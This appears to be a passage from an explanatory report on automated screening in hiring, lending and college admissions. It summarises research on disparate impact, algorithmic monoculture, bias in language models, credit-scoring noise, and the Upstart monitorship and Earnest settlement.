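The largest study of a hiring tool in real use is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which examines pymetrics. It covers about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company supplied the data but had no right to edit or block the research. Its models score each applicant from 0 to 1, with a cut-off of 0.5, and on average they did not recommend 41.8% of applications. A typical position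 drew 2,400 applications, so an employer was unlikely to reconsider applicants the models had not recommended.

The researchers tested for disparate impact with the four-fifths rule, under which US agencies treat it as a warning sign if a group's pass rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. With all positions pooled, pymetrics met this standard. Its models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% of those from Black people, a ratio of 0.90. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, and on that basis 10.6% of positions fell short for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants, by margins too large to be due to chance. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, mistakenly gives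 these as shares of applicants.) If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most successful group in those positions, about 41,000 more applications would have been recommended.

Pooling results across jobs can hide disparities within each job. Suppose a vendor recommends 80% of Black and 60% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 40% of Black and 60% of white applicants for finance jobs. If each group applies to the two kinds of job in equal numbers, both groups average 60%. The company's researchers had earlier published pooled figures and found no problem, and the official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to let vendors pool too.

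The games include no questions about race, and pymetrics tried to remove group differences from each model before using it, but gaps still appeared. The researchers could not tell whether the gaps were justified, because they had no measure of who would have done the job well and no way to check whether a fairer model would have served the employer equally well. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so the counts are probably too low. CV-screening tools may also behave differently from games.

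### Do the tools choose better than recruiters?

Recruiters also reject most applicants, and they do it quickly. Li and colleagues studied 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on the CV alone, and only 10% of the interviews that followed led to a hire.

They built two models to predict whether the company would hire an applicant after an interview. The standard model picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance, while the exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 20%, with a plausible range of 18% to 22%. Another, whose background is rare in the company's records, has a predicted chance of 17%, with a range of 8% to 30%. The standard model ranks the first applicant higher, but the exploring model ranks the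 second higher because the top of the range is higher and the company will learn something from the interview about people with that background.

| Who picks the interviewees | Share who are Black or Hispanic | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models roughly tripled the hiring rate, but the standard model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, while the other more than doubled it. As far as Li and colleagues could find out, most commercial tools are of the standard type, so an employer who wanted the other type would have to know to ask for it.

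These are estimates from old records, since the company never used either model. It knew the outcome only for people its recruiters had interviewed, so Li and colleagues had to infer the rest from similar applicants. They also checked whether recruiters spot something in a CV that isn't in the data. The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and people who got past a strict screener did no better than people who got past a lenient one, which suggests that recruiters don't. A more basic limit is that the models predict who was hired, which only reflects the company's own earlier choices. For a small group of employees with performance ratings, the models' scores tracked the ratings better than scores from a model that imitated recruiters, but Li and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

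Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran an experiment with 70,884 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants who passed a first screening to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide. Recruiters then made every hiring decision, using the interview and a test of language and analytical skills.

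Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 9.73% got an offer, compared with 8.70% of those a person interviewed, although the recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. The AI-interviewed applicants were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be there a month later. Fewer of them reported gender discrimination (3.3% against 6.0%), and 78% of the applicants with a choice picked the AI. However, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they would not talk to a machine, and 7% of interviews had technical problems. Recruiters also needed about twice as long to review an AI-led interview, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

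More offers alone would prove little, because recruiters may be more lenient about interviews they did not conduct. The retention figures are better evidence, and in a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report that the people hired were no less productive. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study ended. The experiment is good evidence for using AI to conduct interviews, but it did not test using AI to judge candidates, since the recruiters kept their own criteria.

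Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), two of whom are affiliated with micro1, tested micro1's ratings in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview. Recruiters who saw the AI's report assessed half of them, and recruiters who saw only the CV and a keyword score assessed the other half. A hiring manager who didn't know which group each candidate came from then interviewed everyone on the shortlists, and passed 46% of those picked with the report against 29% of the others. Because the sample was small, the true gain could be anything from about 1 to 34 percentage points. A second experiment, with 34,493 applicants for one junior post, found a gain of 20 points, with a margin of error that just includes zero.

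Part of the gain seems to come from catching exaggeration. About a fifth of the applicants who finished the interview in the second experiment had listed a required skill that they could not demonstrate, according to the AI's assessment. A human expert who reviewed 60 recordings agreed with 96% of such assessments. But the interview also selected people for their willingness to be questioned by a machine, a criterion no employer had written down. Three quarters of those invited never completed the interview, which took 30 to 40 minutes, and Aka and colleagues think those who did were keener to find a job. They also cite a trial by Avery and colleagues with about 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs, in which requiring a recorded, AI-scored interview cut the number who continued by 53% and put off women and the best-qualified applicants most.

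There is fairly good evidence that the tools predict success better than recruiters reading CVs, if success is measured by the employer's own later decision. There is much less evidence about how people perform once hired, and most of it comes from one occupation. Whether the tools widen or narrow access to jobs depends on their design. Aka and colleagues cite work by Bo Cowgill in which a screening model raised interview rates for non-traditional candidates, while Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which people advised by an algorithm discriminated more than people deciding alone.

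### Language models and matched CVs

A general-purpose language model isn't built from one employer's hiring record, so researchers test it much as they test human employers, with applications that are identical except for the name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) modelled their test on a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applications with white-sounding names than for those with Black-sounding names. Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models 24,024 matched pairs of applications.

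The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Gender results were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected in the later stages of training and have since improved, which fits the results but is hard for outsiders to confirm. They had every model answer in a single word, with step-by-step reasoning switched off where it existed, and a commercial tool might not work that way.

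Small gaps in a test like this can become large ones in use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with prompts under which leading models showed almost no bias. They then added what a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10%. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates, even though every prompt warned against bias. Removing names would not have eliminated the gaps, because the candidate's college also affected the models' decisions. The models' explanations for those decisions sounded neutral. Karvonen and Marks could bring the gaps below 2.5 points by editing how a model represents race and gender internally, but an employer that rents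 a model through a vendor can't normally do that.

The direction of the bias can also change with the question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, all much weaker than today's best, to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs in twelve versions with the same work history, education and skills. Every model's estimates were 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. Much of the gap arose because the CVs described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic". When the wording was the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models asked to act as an ordinary recruiter. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), the effects of race and gender varied between models and even between CVs. A vendor's test that finds no bias in a model is therefore weak evidence that the same model will be unbiased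 with a particular employer's prompt.

Language models can favor some job applicants for reasons unrelated to protected groups. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 human-written CVs from before AI writing tools became common, had several language models rewrite them, and asked the models to choose between versions. Most models tended to choose their own version over the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. Telling the model to ignore where a CV came from, or having smaller models vote alongside it, reduced the preference by 17% to 63%. People who write their own CVs are not a legally protected group, so a test for differences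 between protected groups would not measure this preference.

### One vendor, many employers

A quirk like that matters more if every employer's tool has it. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, for many institutions relying on the same or similar algorithms. An applicant then risks systemic rejection, which means being rejected everywhere they apply.

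Suppose someone applies for ten jobs, and each employer's screen rejects 41.8% of applicants, the average at pymetrics. If the screens are independent, the chance of failing all ten is 0.418 to the tenth power, or about 0.016%. If all ten employers use the same model, the chance is 41.8%, because an applicant who fails one screen fails them all.

| Out of 10,000 people | Ten independent screens | One shared screen |
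|---|---|---|
| Refused by all ten | about 2 | 4,180 |
| Passed by all ten | about 45 | 5,820 |
| Average number of screens passed | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The two columns have the same rejection rate at each employer and the same average number of screens passed per applicant. They differ only in how those passes are spread across applicants.

The real figure at pymetrics lies between the two. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% failed every screen, which would be 400 in 10,000. Most employers had their own model, although 42 models served more than one company. But all the models used the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days, so one poor performance could hurt an applicant in all ten applications. Bommasani and colleagues also had the company run 939 applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful person passed 52. When the researchers limited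 people to jobs related to those they had applied for, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%. If the models had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

The vendor doesn't cause all of the excess, since ten recruiters who never spoke to each other would also tend to refuse the same weak candidate. Bommasani and colleagues answer that in the data from Kline, Rose and Walters, refusals by different companies were statistically independent. But those applications were invented and designed to be equally appealing, so the companies had little reason to agree on whom to refuse, whereas real applicants differ more. The 4% figure also comes from unusually active applicants, since most people in the data applied through pymetrics only once.

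### When a better algorithm leads to worse hires

Monoculture can hurt employers too. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or use a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

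Kleinberg and Raghavan make two assumptions about two firms that hire in turn. One is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first candidate on either list is better on average than the second. The other is that the firm choosing second makes a better hire if the first firm used a less accurate ranking. They prove that under these assumptions, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should use whatever the other does, even though the two firms would make better hires on average if neither used it.

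The effect appears with as few as three candidates, worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. In this example, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's likelihood by 0.5 for recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm. The recruiters then put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

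| | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms buy it and end up with 2.236 each instead of 2.241. With a shared list, the second firm takes the next name. Both firms miss the best candidate if the list wrongly puts her last, which happens 12.7% of the time. When each firm uses its own recruiters, the second firm judges the candidates independently, and both miss her only 11.6% of the time, although each recruiter is less accurate than the algorithm.

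The loss in this example is tiny, and a much more accurate algorithm would turn it into a gain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes from a related model that the risk to overall welfare does not look serious, and *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that firms can do much better if they account for rivals using the same list. But independence becomes more valuable when there are many firms. Peng and Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) shows that if extreme errors are rare, many firms judging separately will together hire almost only the strongest applicants, because a strong applicant has many chances to impress at least one of them.

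### What each employer answers for

The best objection to the worry about systemic rejection is that the software doesn't change the number of jobs. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, imagine 100 candidates and 90 firms with one job each. Ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. If the first firm passes over the runner-up, the next one hires her. Peng and Garg find the same result in their larger market, and also find that under a shared ranking more of the people who are hired get the job they wanted most. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that getting past a screen is worth much to someone who isn't hired.

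This is right about the total. The 4,180 people in the table would not all be unemployed, because employers with vacancies left would have to lower their cut-offs. But it matters who the ten are and why. When firms judge differently, an applicant rejected in one round may do better in the next, when different firms are hiring. Under a shared and stable ranking, the same people can lose each time, perhaps on a criterion that no employer has examined. The graduate can apply elsewhere if one insurer dislikes gaps in CVs, but if every insurer buys a ranking that penalises gaps, the penalty works more like a rule for entering the profession, which needs a better justification than one firm's taste.

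An employer that says it answers only for its own choice usually relies on there being other employers. It can say that the four in ten applicants it refused were free to try elsewhere. That defence fails when employers share a screen, and the employer may not know it fails, because only the vendor has the results from all its clients. The employer also could not tell from its own figures how much its choice of screen matters to others. If one of the ten employers in the table switched to an independent screen that was just as strict, it would still refuse 41.8% of applicants, but the share refused by all ten would fall from 41.8% to 17.5%.

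## How does lending use scores, and what do the studies find?

Lenders rely on common screening tools more openly than employers do. American lenders mostly check the same few credit scores, which are based on records of people's loans and repayments kept by three companies called credit bureaus. A bad record can therefore follow a borrower from bank to bank. But lenders also learn whether the people they accept repay, which is a clearer outcome to predict than whether someone will be "a good employee", and regulators have inspected lending decisions for decades.

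### From a credit file to an interest rate

Lenders tell credit bureaus whether their customers are keeping up with payments. Companies such as FICO and VantageScore turn these reports into a score that ranks people by their risk of default. A lender usually puts that score into its own model, together with facts from the application such as income and the size of the loan. Some lenders add alternative data, which comes from outside the usual credit file, such as a borrower's education or the money going in and out of a bank account.

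The lender then turns the predicted risk into an interest rate. Under risk-based pricing, riskier borrowers pay more, so that those who repay cover the losses on those who don't. Suppose a lender pays 5% for the money it lends for a year and recovers 40% of a loan that goes bad. If p is the chance of default, it breaks even at the rate r for which

(1 − p)(1 + r) + 0.4p = 1.05

| Chance of default | Break-even interest rate |
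|---|---|
| 2% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 12.2% |
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 30% | 32.9% |

A limit on the interest rate then also determines who is refused. The online lending platform Upstart (2017) told its regulator in a letter that it accepted only applicants whose predicted risk called for an annual rate below 29.99%. The limit was 16% for New York residents and 12% for Connecticut residents, presumably because of state caps on interest, which are meant to protect borrowers. With the costs in the example, the lender would refuse anyone with more than about a 28% chance of default under the general limit, 14% in New York and 10% in Connecticut. Someone with a 12% chance of default could therefore borrow in New York but not in Connecticut.

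### Why lenders test their models

*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent study of how lenders check their models. It draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists in the American financial industry. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the credit-discrimination laws described a unit responsible for following those laws. Many employers that use hiring software have no similar unit, although discrimination in hiring is also illegal.

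Black and colleagues attribute the difference to supervision. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission mostly waits for someone to complain, while financial regulators routinely send examiners into banks, whether or not they suspect anything. A lawyer at one lender said the company looked for fairer models "more to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam" than out of fear of being sued. Lenders also have a financial reason to check a model's accuracy, because a bank that misjudges risk loses money and can see the losses in its accounts.

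A typical lender first rates each model by how directly it affects customers. Staff then sort the candidate input variables into green, yellow and red lists, with obvious proxies for race or sex on the red list. For the riskiest models, they also compare approval rates between groups. Outside the mortgage market, lenders generally don't know an applicant's race, so they estimate it from surname and address. If they find a large gap in approval rates, they look for another model and write a memo for the regulator. The memo lists the variables, the test results and any fairer alternatives, with the reasons for adopting or rejecting each alternative. CarCorp, by contrast, dropped several possible targets without having to justify the choice to anyone.

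The quality of this work varies widely. Many lenders test only for race and sex, though the law also protects other groups. One interviewee's bank often skipped the statistical tests if a model used ordinary credit data, partly because the bank wasn't sure what it would change. Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from smaller lenders, and interviewees may have described their own compliance work generously. The interviews took place before the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from Regulation B in 2026, so lenders may now be doing less.

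### Does software charge people the same price?

If Black borrowers pay higher interest rates than white borrowers, the reason could be discrimination or a difference in risk. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) separated the two by studying mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that take on the risk of default. The companies charge lenders for that risk according to the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the home's value. If two borrowers match on both, any difference in their rates can't be payment for the risk of default.

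*Black, Latino borrowers pay higher interest, study finds*, a Mortgage Professional America article on an early version of the research, reports that Black and Latino borrowers paid 5.6 to 8.6 basis points more than white and Asian borrowers on loans to buy a home, and 3 basis points more on refinancing. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a $200,000 purchase loan would cost roughly $110 to $170 more a year. In total, the extra interest came to between $250 million and $500 million a year. Later versions give different figures, but the early version already found a gap at both online and in-person lenders.

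An online lender can produce such a gap without seeing the borrower, for instance by charging more to people who are unlikely to shop around. In slides on the project, Morse (2018) argues that this extra profit has nothing to do with credit risk, so any resulting difference between ethnic groups is disparate impact. A lender could reply that most businesses charge what their customers will pay. The data can show that the extra charge isn't for risk, but not whether that makes it illegitimate.

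*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when lenders replace older statistical methods with machine learning. It used 9.4 million American mortgages from 2009 to 2013 to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind within three years. The older method, logistic regression, gives each fact about a borrower a fixed weight. The newer one, a random forest, averages many decision trees and can pick up more complicated patterns. Neither model used race. The study then simulated a competitive market in which lenders set rates with one method or the other.

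| Group | Approved, older method | Approved, newer method | Rate relative to average, older method | Rate relative to average, newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | +0.022 | +0.060 |

The newer method approves slightly more people in every group, with the largest increase among Black applicants, but it also widens the gap in average interest rates between Black and white non-Hispanic borrowers from 0.105 to 0.150 percentage points. In a VoxEU article on an early version of the study, the researchers report that about 65% of white and Asian borrowers looked less risky under the newer method, compared with about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

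Most of the newer method's gain in accuracy came from its flexibility rather than from inferring borrowers' race from the other data. Fuster and colleagues tested this by giving the older method the borrowers' race, which produced less than a tenth of the total gain. If the risk of default rises gently as credit scores fall, then sharply near the bottom, a simple model undercharges the people at the bottom. A flexible model charges them more, and the group with more members there pays more on average. Removing proxies for race would therefore leave much of the gap in place. However, the study simulates the lenders, and its data cover only people who had already obtained a mortgage.

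### A noisy score is not a biased rule

A lender can also treat a group badly because it has less information about the group's members. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, combined credit records for 50 million Americans with data on property, income and ethnicity. They measured the accuracy of a common credit score by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. The AUC was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. Nobody can see whether a refused applicant would have repaid the mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson looked at whether refused applicants repaid their other debts, such as car loans.

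This causes harm even when two groups have the same base rate of default. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each contain 500 safe borrowers, with a 5% chance of default, and 500 risky ones, with a 25% chance. A lender breaks even on borrowers with a 10% chance of default. Using its data, it classifies 90% of the first group correctly but only 70% of the second, where many applicants have thin files, meaning records with few loans or few years of history.

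| | Group with full files | Group with thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Safe borrowers who look safe | 450 | 350 |
| Risky borrowers who look safe | 50 | 150 |
| Default rate among those who look safe | 7% | 11% |
| Lender's decision on those who look safe | Approve | Refuse |

The lender applies the same 10% cut-off to accurate predictions of each category's risk. It approves 500 people in the first group and nobody in the second, although both contain equally good borrowers. The lender can't fix this by deleting a penalty for people from certain neighbourhoods, because it never added one. It could relax the cut-off for the second group and lose money on the loans, or find data that separate the 350 from the 150.

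Blattner and Nelson tried to close the accuracy gap by training separate models for each group and by giving minority borrowers more weight in training. Neither made much difference, even with advanced machine learning. Differences in what the credit files contained, such as the number and variety of past loans, explained about half of the accuracy gap. Blattner and Nelson estimate that if scores were equally precise for everyone, the gap in mortgage approvals would shrink by up to half. The estimate depends on a model of how lenders decide, but two quite different methods gave similar measures of the noise in the scores.

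Thin files also perpetuate themselves, because someone who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one. Alternative data could break this cycle, and lenders often defend using it on those grounds. But the extra data must distinguish safe from risky borrowers within the group, not just add another fact on which the group does badly. Both problems can arise together in the mortgage market, since Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues report that Black and Hispanic borrowers have higher default rates as well as higher refusal rates.

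### Choosing among equally accurate models

Even with fixed data, a lender may be able to choose between equally accurate models. Suppose two models each make 50 wrongful refusals and 50 bad loans on the same 1,000 applicants. With one model, 30 of the wrongful refusals are of Black applicants, and with the other, only 15. The lender would do about equally well with either. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls this predictive multiplicity, and distinguishes it from procedural multiplicity, in which models reach equally accurate predictions in different ways. It describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for everyone, though one was influenced by gender and the other relied on facts such as income and tax history. A lender that had both models could choose the one whose criteria it is prepared to defend.

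A less discriminatory algorithm is a model that serves the lender's purpose about as well as the existing one but has less disparate impact. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that one almost always exists when a model has a disparate impact, and that businesses should have to make reasonable efforts to find it. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) makes the slightly more cautious claim that there are often many equally accurate ways to select people, some with more disparate impact than others.

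Most of the lenders in the study by Black and colleagues looked for fairer models by "drop-one" analysis, removing one variable and retraining the model to see whether the approval gap narrowed. This works for a model with a dozen variables, but in a complex model the remaining variables can often make up for the missing one. A few lenders instead trained thousands of models with different variables and settings, measured the accuracy and approval gap of each, and chose the fairest model that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. Some practitioners thought it was legally safe to use race to choose among finished models but not to train them. Many lenders go further and forbid developers to see any racial data. One engineer said developers were told to change a model without being allowed to see what was wrong with it.

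The tolerance of 1% or 2% is a value judgment, and the lender's business managers usually make it. Some lenders accept no loss of accuracy at all. One interviewee complained that modellers would treat a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why the same loss should be unacceptable when it would reduce a racial gap. Several interviewees wanted the CFPB to specify how large a loss is acceptable.

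### The Upstart monitorship

Banks and investors make loans using Upstart's model, which predicts both default and early repayment, since early repayment also costs lenders money. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a report arguing that companies like Upstart charged graduates of historically black and Hispanic-serving colleges more than similar borrowers from elsewhere. Upstart disputed the findings. That December it signed an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), a civil-rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model as a neutral monitor.

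Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores to grouping them by graduates' earnings. It also adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group, so that these colleges as a group counted the same as the others. A college's results could still help or hurt its graduates, but only relative to similar colleges.

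Relman Colfax found no evidence that any single variable served mainly as a stand-in for race, sex or age, and no gap in interest rates that met its threshold for concern. But Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants', the threshold below which the firm looks for an alternative model. It searched for one by changing the variables and settings of Upstart's model, and its *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) discusses two of the candidates. Upstart measures accuracy by an error score, so lower is better.

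| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Better | Better, and at least 90% |
| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Estimated profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so either model would have raised its direct income. Its partners would have borne the losses, and Upstart argued that they would take their money elsewhere if its predictions became less accurate. The profit estimates probably make the alternatives look worse than they are, because they assume the existing model is always right. Model 2 was also as good as the existing model at predicting default alone.

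Upstart and the monitor disagreed about when a less accurate model is accurate enough. The monitor reasoned that no model performs exactly as it did in testing, and that Upstart accepts this uncertainty whenever it adopts a model. It argued that Upstart should therefore also accept a fairer model whose average error falls within the existing model's likely range. The monitor put that range at 10 points either way, which included Model 2 but not Model 4. Upstart preferred to run both models on the same data and compare them directly.

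The two tests can give different results. Suppose the existing model's errors on five batches of loans are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and the alternative's error is five points higher on every batch. The existing model's average error is 500, with a margin of about 7, so the monitor would accept the alternative's average of 505. Upstart would reject the alternative because it did worse on all five batches.

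Upstart's method is better for detecting whether one model is less accurate than another. But a real difference can be too small to matter, which was the monitor's main argument. In a trial on older loans, an alternative that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period was only 0.4 points worse on later ones, though information from the later loans had helped shape that alternative. But the monitor's range would have been about 5 points instead of 10 if the firm had counted 15 test batches instead of five, so a lender could weaken its obligation to adopt a fairer model simply by testing more. Neither method directly shows how much profit a lender should give up to approve more Black applicants.

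Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended a method for future models instead of recommending Model 2. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including tests before every update and the 90% threshold, but not the rule on accuracy. The monitor warned that lenders will rarely adopt an alternative if it must match the existing model's accuracy exactly, and that the testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart offered a special programme with lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it. The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement. According to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024),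 Upstart maintained that its own measures achieved "the same fairness objectives".

Under Bovens's definition, the monitor could question Upstart and judge its answers, but the only consequence it could impose was a critical report. The monitor knew of no court decision on a comparable case and conceded that a judge might side with Upstart. The monitor, Upstart and both advocacy groups asked regulators for guidance. Although Upstart had opened its model to more scrutiny than most lenders accept, Upstart still controlled the decision about the trade-off.

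### The Earnest settlement

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, which has the power to sue, got further with another lender. In July 2025, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) reported an agreement with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans. The settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the criteria the office objected to.

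Until September 2017 Earnest's refinancing model used the "cohort default rate", the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. An applicant could therefore lose points because other people from the same college had defaulted, and the office alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to be penalised. Until June 2023 Earnest also automatically refused anyone who was not a US citizen or permanent resident, before considering whether they could repay.

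The office objected to human judgement as well. Until 2018 Earnest's staff could override the model without a written policy on overrides, and might give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Earnest later designed a model at least partly to reproduce decisions from the earlier process. The office also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact and had given some refused applicants inaccurate reasons.

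Earnest denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $2.5 million. It may no longer use the cohort default rate or a college's rank, refuse people automatically for lacking a green card, or ask applicants for access to their social-media accounts. It must test its models and automatic refusal rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must record each model's training data, settings, dates of use and test results, and the thresholds in each refusal rule. A named person must be accountable for those rules, and a team with its own chair must oversee the models. Earnest must report to the attorney general after an initial review and then every year for three years, and hand over the underlying data on request.

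When Upstart's monitorship ended, by contrast, its model still considered which college a borrower had attended. Whether college is treated as a fair criterion for a loan has therefore depended partly on the lender and who was investigating it. No court ruled on the allegations against Earnest, and the settlement does not specify how much accuracy the company must give up if one of its annual tests finds a gap.

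## How do admissions use scores, and what has gone wrong?

Lenders can check whether borrowers repay, but universities have no agreed outcome to predict. A student who drops out may still have been a reasonable choice, and one who graduates may have taken the place of someone who would have gained more from attending. Universities that automate part of their selection therefore often train a model to match the judgments of their past admissions readers.

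### What colleges score now

In autumn 2025 Virginia Tech replaced one of the two people who read each application essay with an AI model. Applicants write four short essays, which are scored on a 12-point scale. A third person used to step in if the two readers' scores were more than four points apart, but now a second person steps in if the reader and the model differ by more than two points. The university trained the model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric, according to Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*. In its announcement, Virginia Tech says that the model only confirms human scores and that staff make every admissions decision.

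Virginia Tech had 57,622 applicants for about 7,000 places, and a person needs about two minutes per essay. Reading every essay a second time would therefore take roughly 7,700 hours. The university expects to save at least 8,000 hours, so either it thinks the model and the human reader will nearly always agree, or its estimate ignores cases where they disagree.

Agreement between the reader and the model is also weaker evidence of an accurate score than it looks. If the model has learned past readers' habits, and today's reader undervalues the same kind of essay they did, the two scores will match and nobody will review the essay again. The tighter two-point limit helps only when the reader and the model make different mistakes.

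The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) has scored applicants' essays by computer since 2019. Its student newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel, revealed this in early 2025 in *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing*. The article reports that the vendor, Measurement Incorporated, trained its Project Essay Grade engine on scores from the admissions office's "strongest evaluators". The engine gives each essay one to four points for the quality of the writing, not its content. UNC does not use the score to make a first cut of applicants, and admissions readers can override it.

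The university also maintains that AI makes no admissions decisions. But The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC uses AI in admissions review process, documents show how* (2025) describes staff presentations from January 2023, when the office had to move 700 North Carolina residents from "admit" to the waiting list or rejection. The presentations told application readers to pay attention to the essay score, along with extracurricular activities and personal qualities, when reversing decisions. A low essay score could have been decisive for a borderline applicant without being the only reason.

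The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) uses AI to question applicants about their research. A student uploads a paper to a tool called VIVA, which generates questions about it and records the student's answers on video for Caltech's faculty to review. Caltech's *Research Papers and Publications* recommends the interview but doesn't require it. About 10% of recent early applicants did the interview, according to the Los Angeles Times. *Viva VIVA!*, from the vendor InitialView, explains how the tool generates questions but not what data the underlying model was trained on.

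VIVA doesn't make admissions decisions, but it can affect what the faculty see. InitialView reports that most students who struggle with the interview never send it to a college, and that some then wonder whether to mention their research. A shy student who did the work might also decide not to send the interview. It is also unclear who would be accountable for a bad question. InitialView says it created the tool "in connection with Caltech", while Caltech describes it on its page as a third-party product "not affiliated with Caltech".

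Other colleges want summaries instead of scores. Stony Brook University in New York is testing tools that summarise essays and recommendation letters and point out, for example, that an applicant looked after siblings at home. But the tools still need criteria for what to include, and a busy reader may never learn what they left out.

### Predicting who will accept

Enrolment models predict whether an applicant will enrol, rather than how good the applicant is. Colleges need to estimate the yield rate, the share of accepted applicants who enrol, because too many students would exceed the space in dormitories and too few would cause a budget shortfall.

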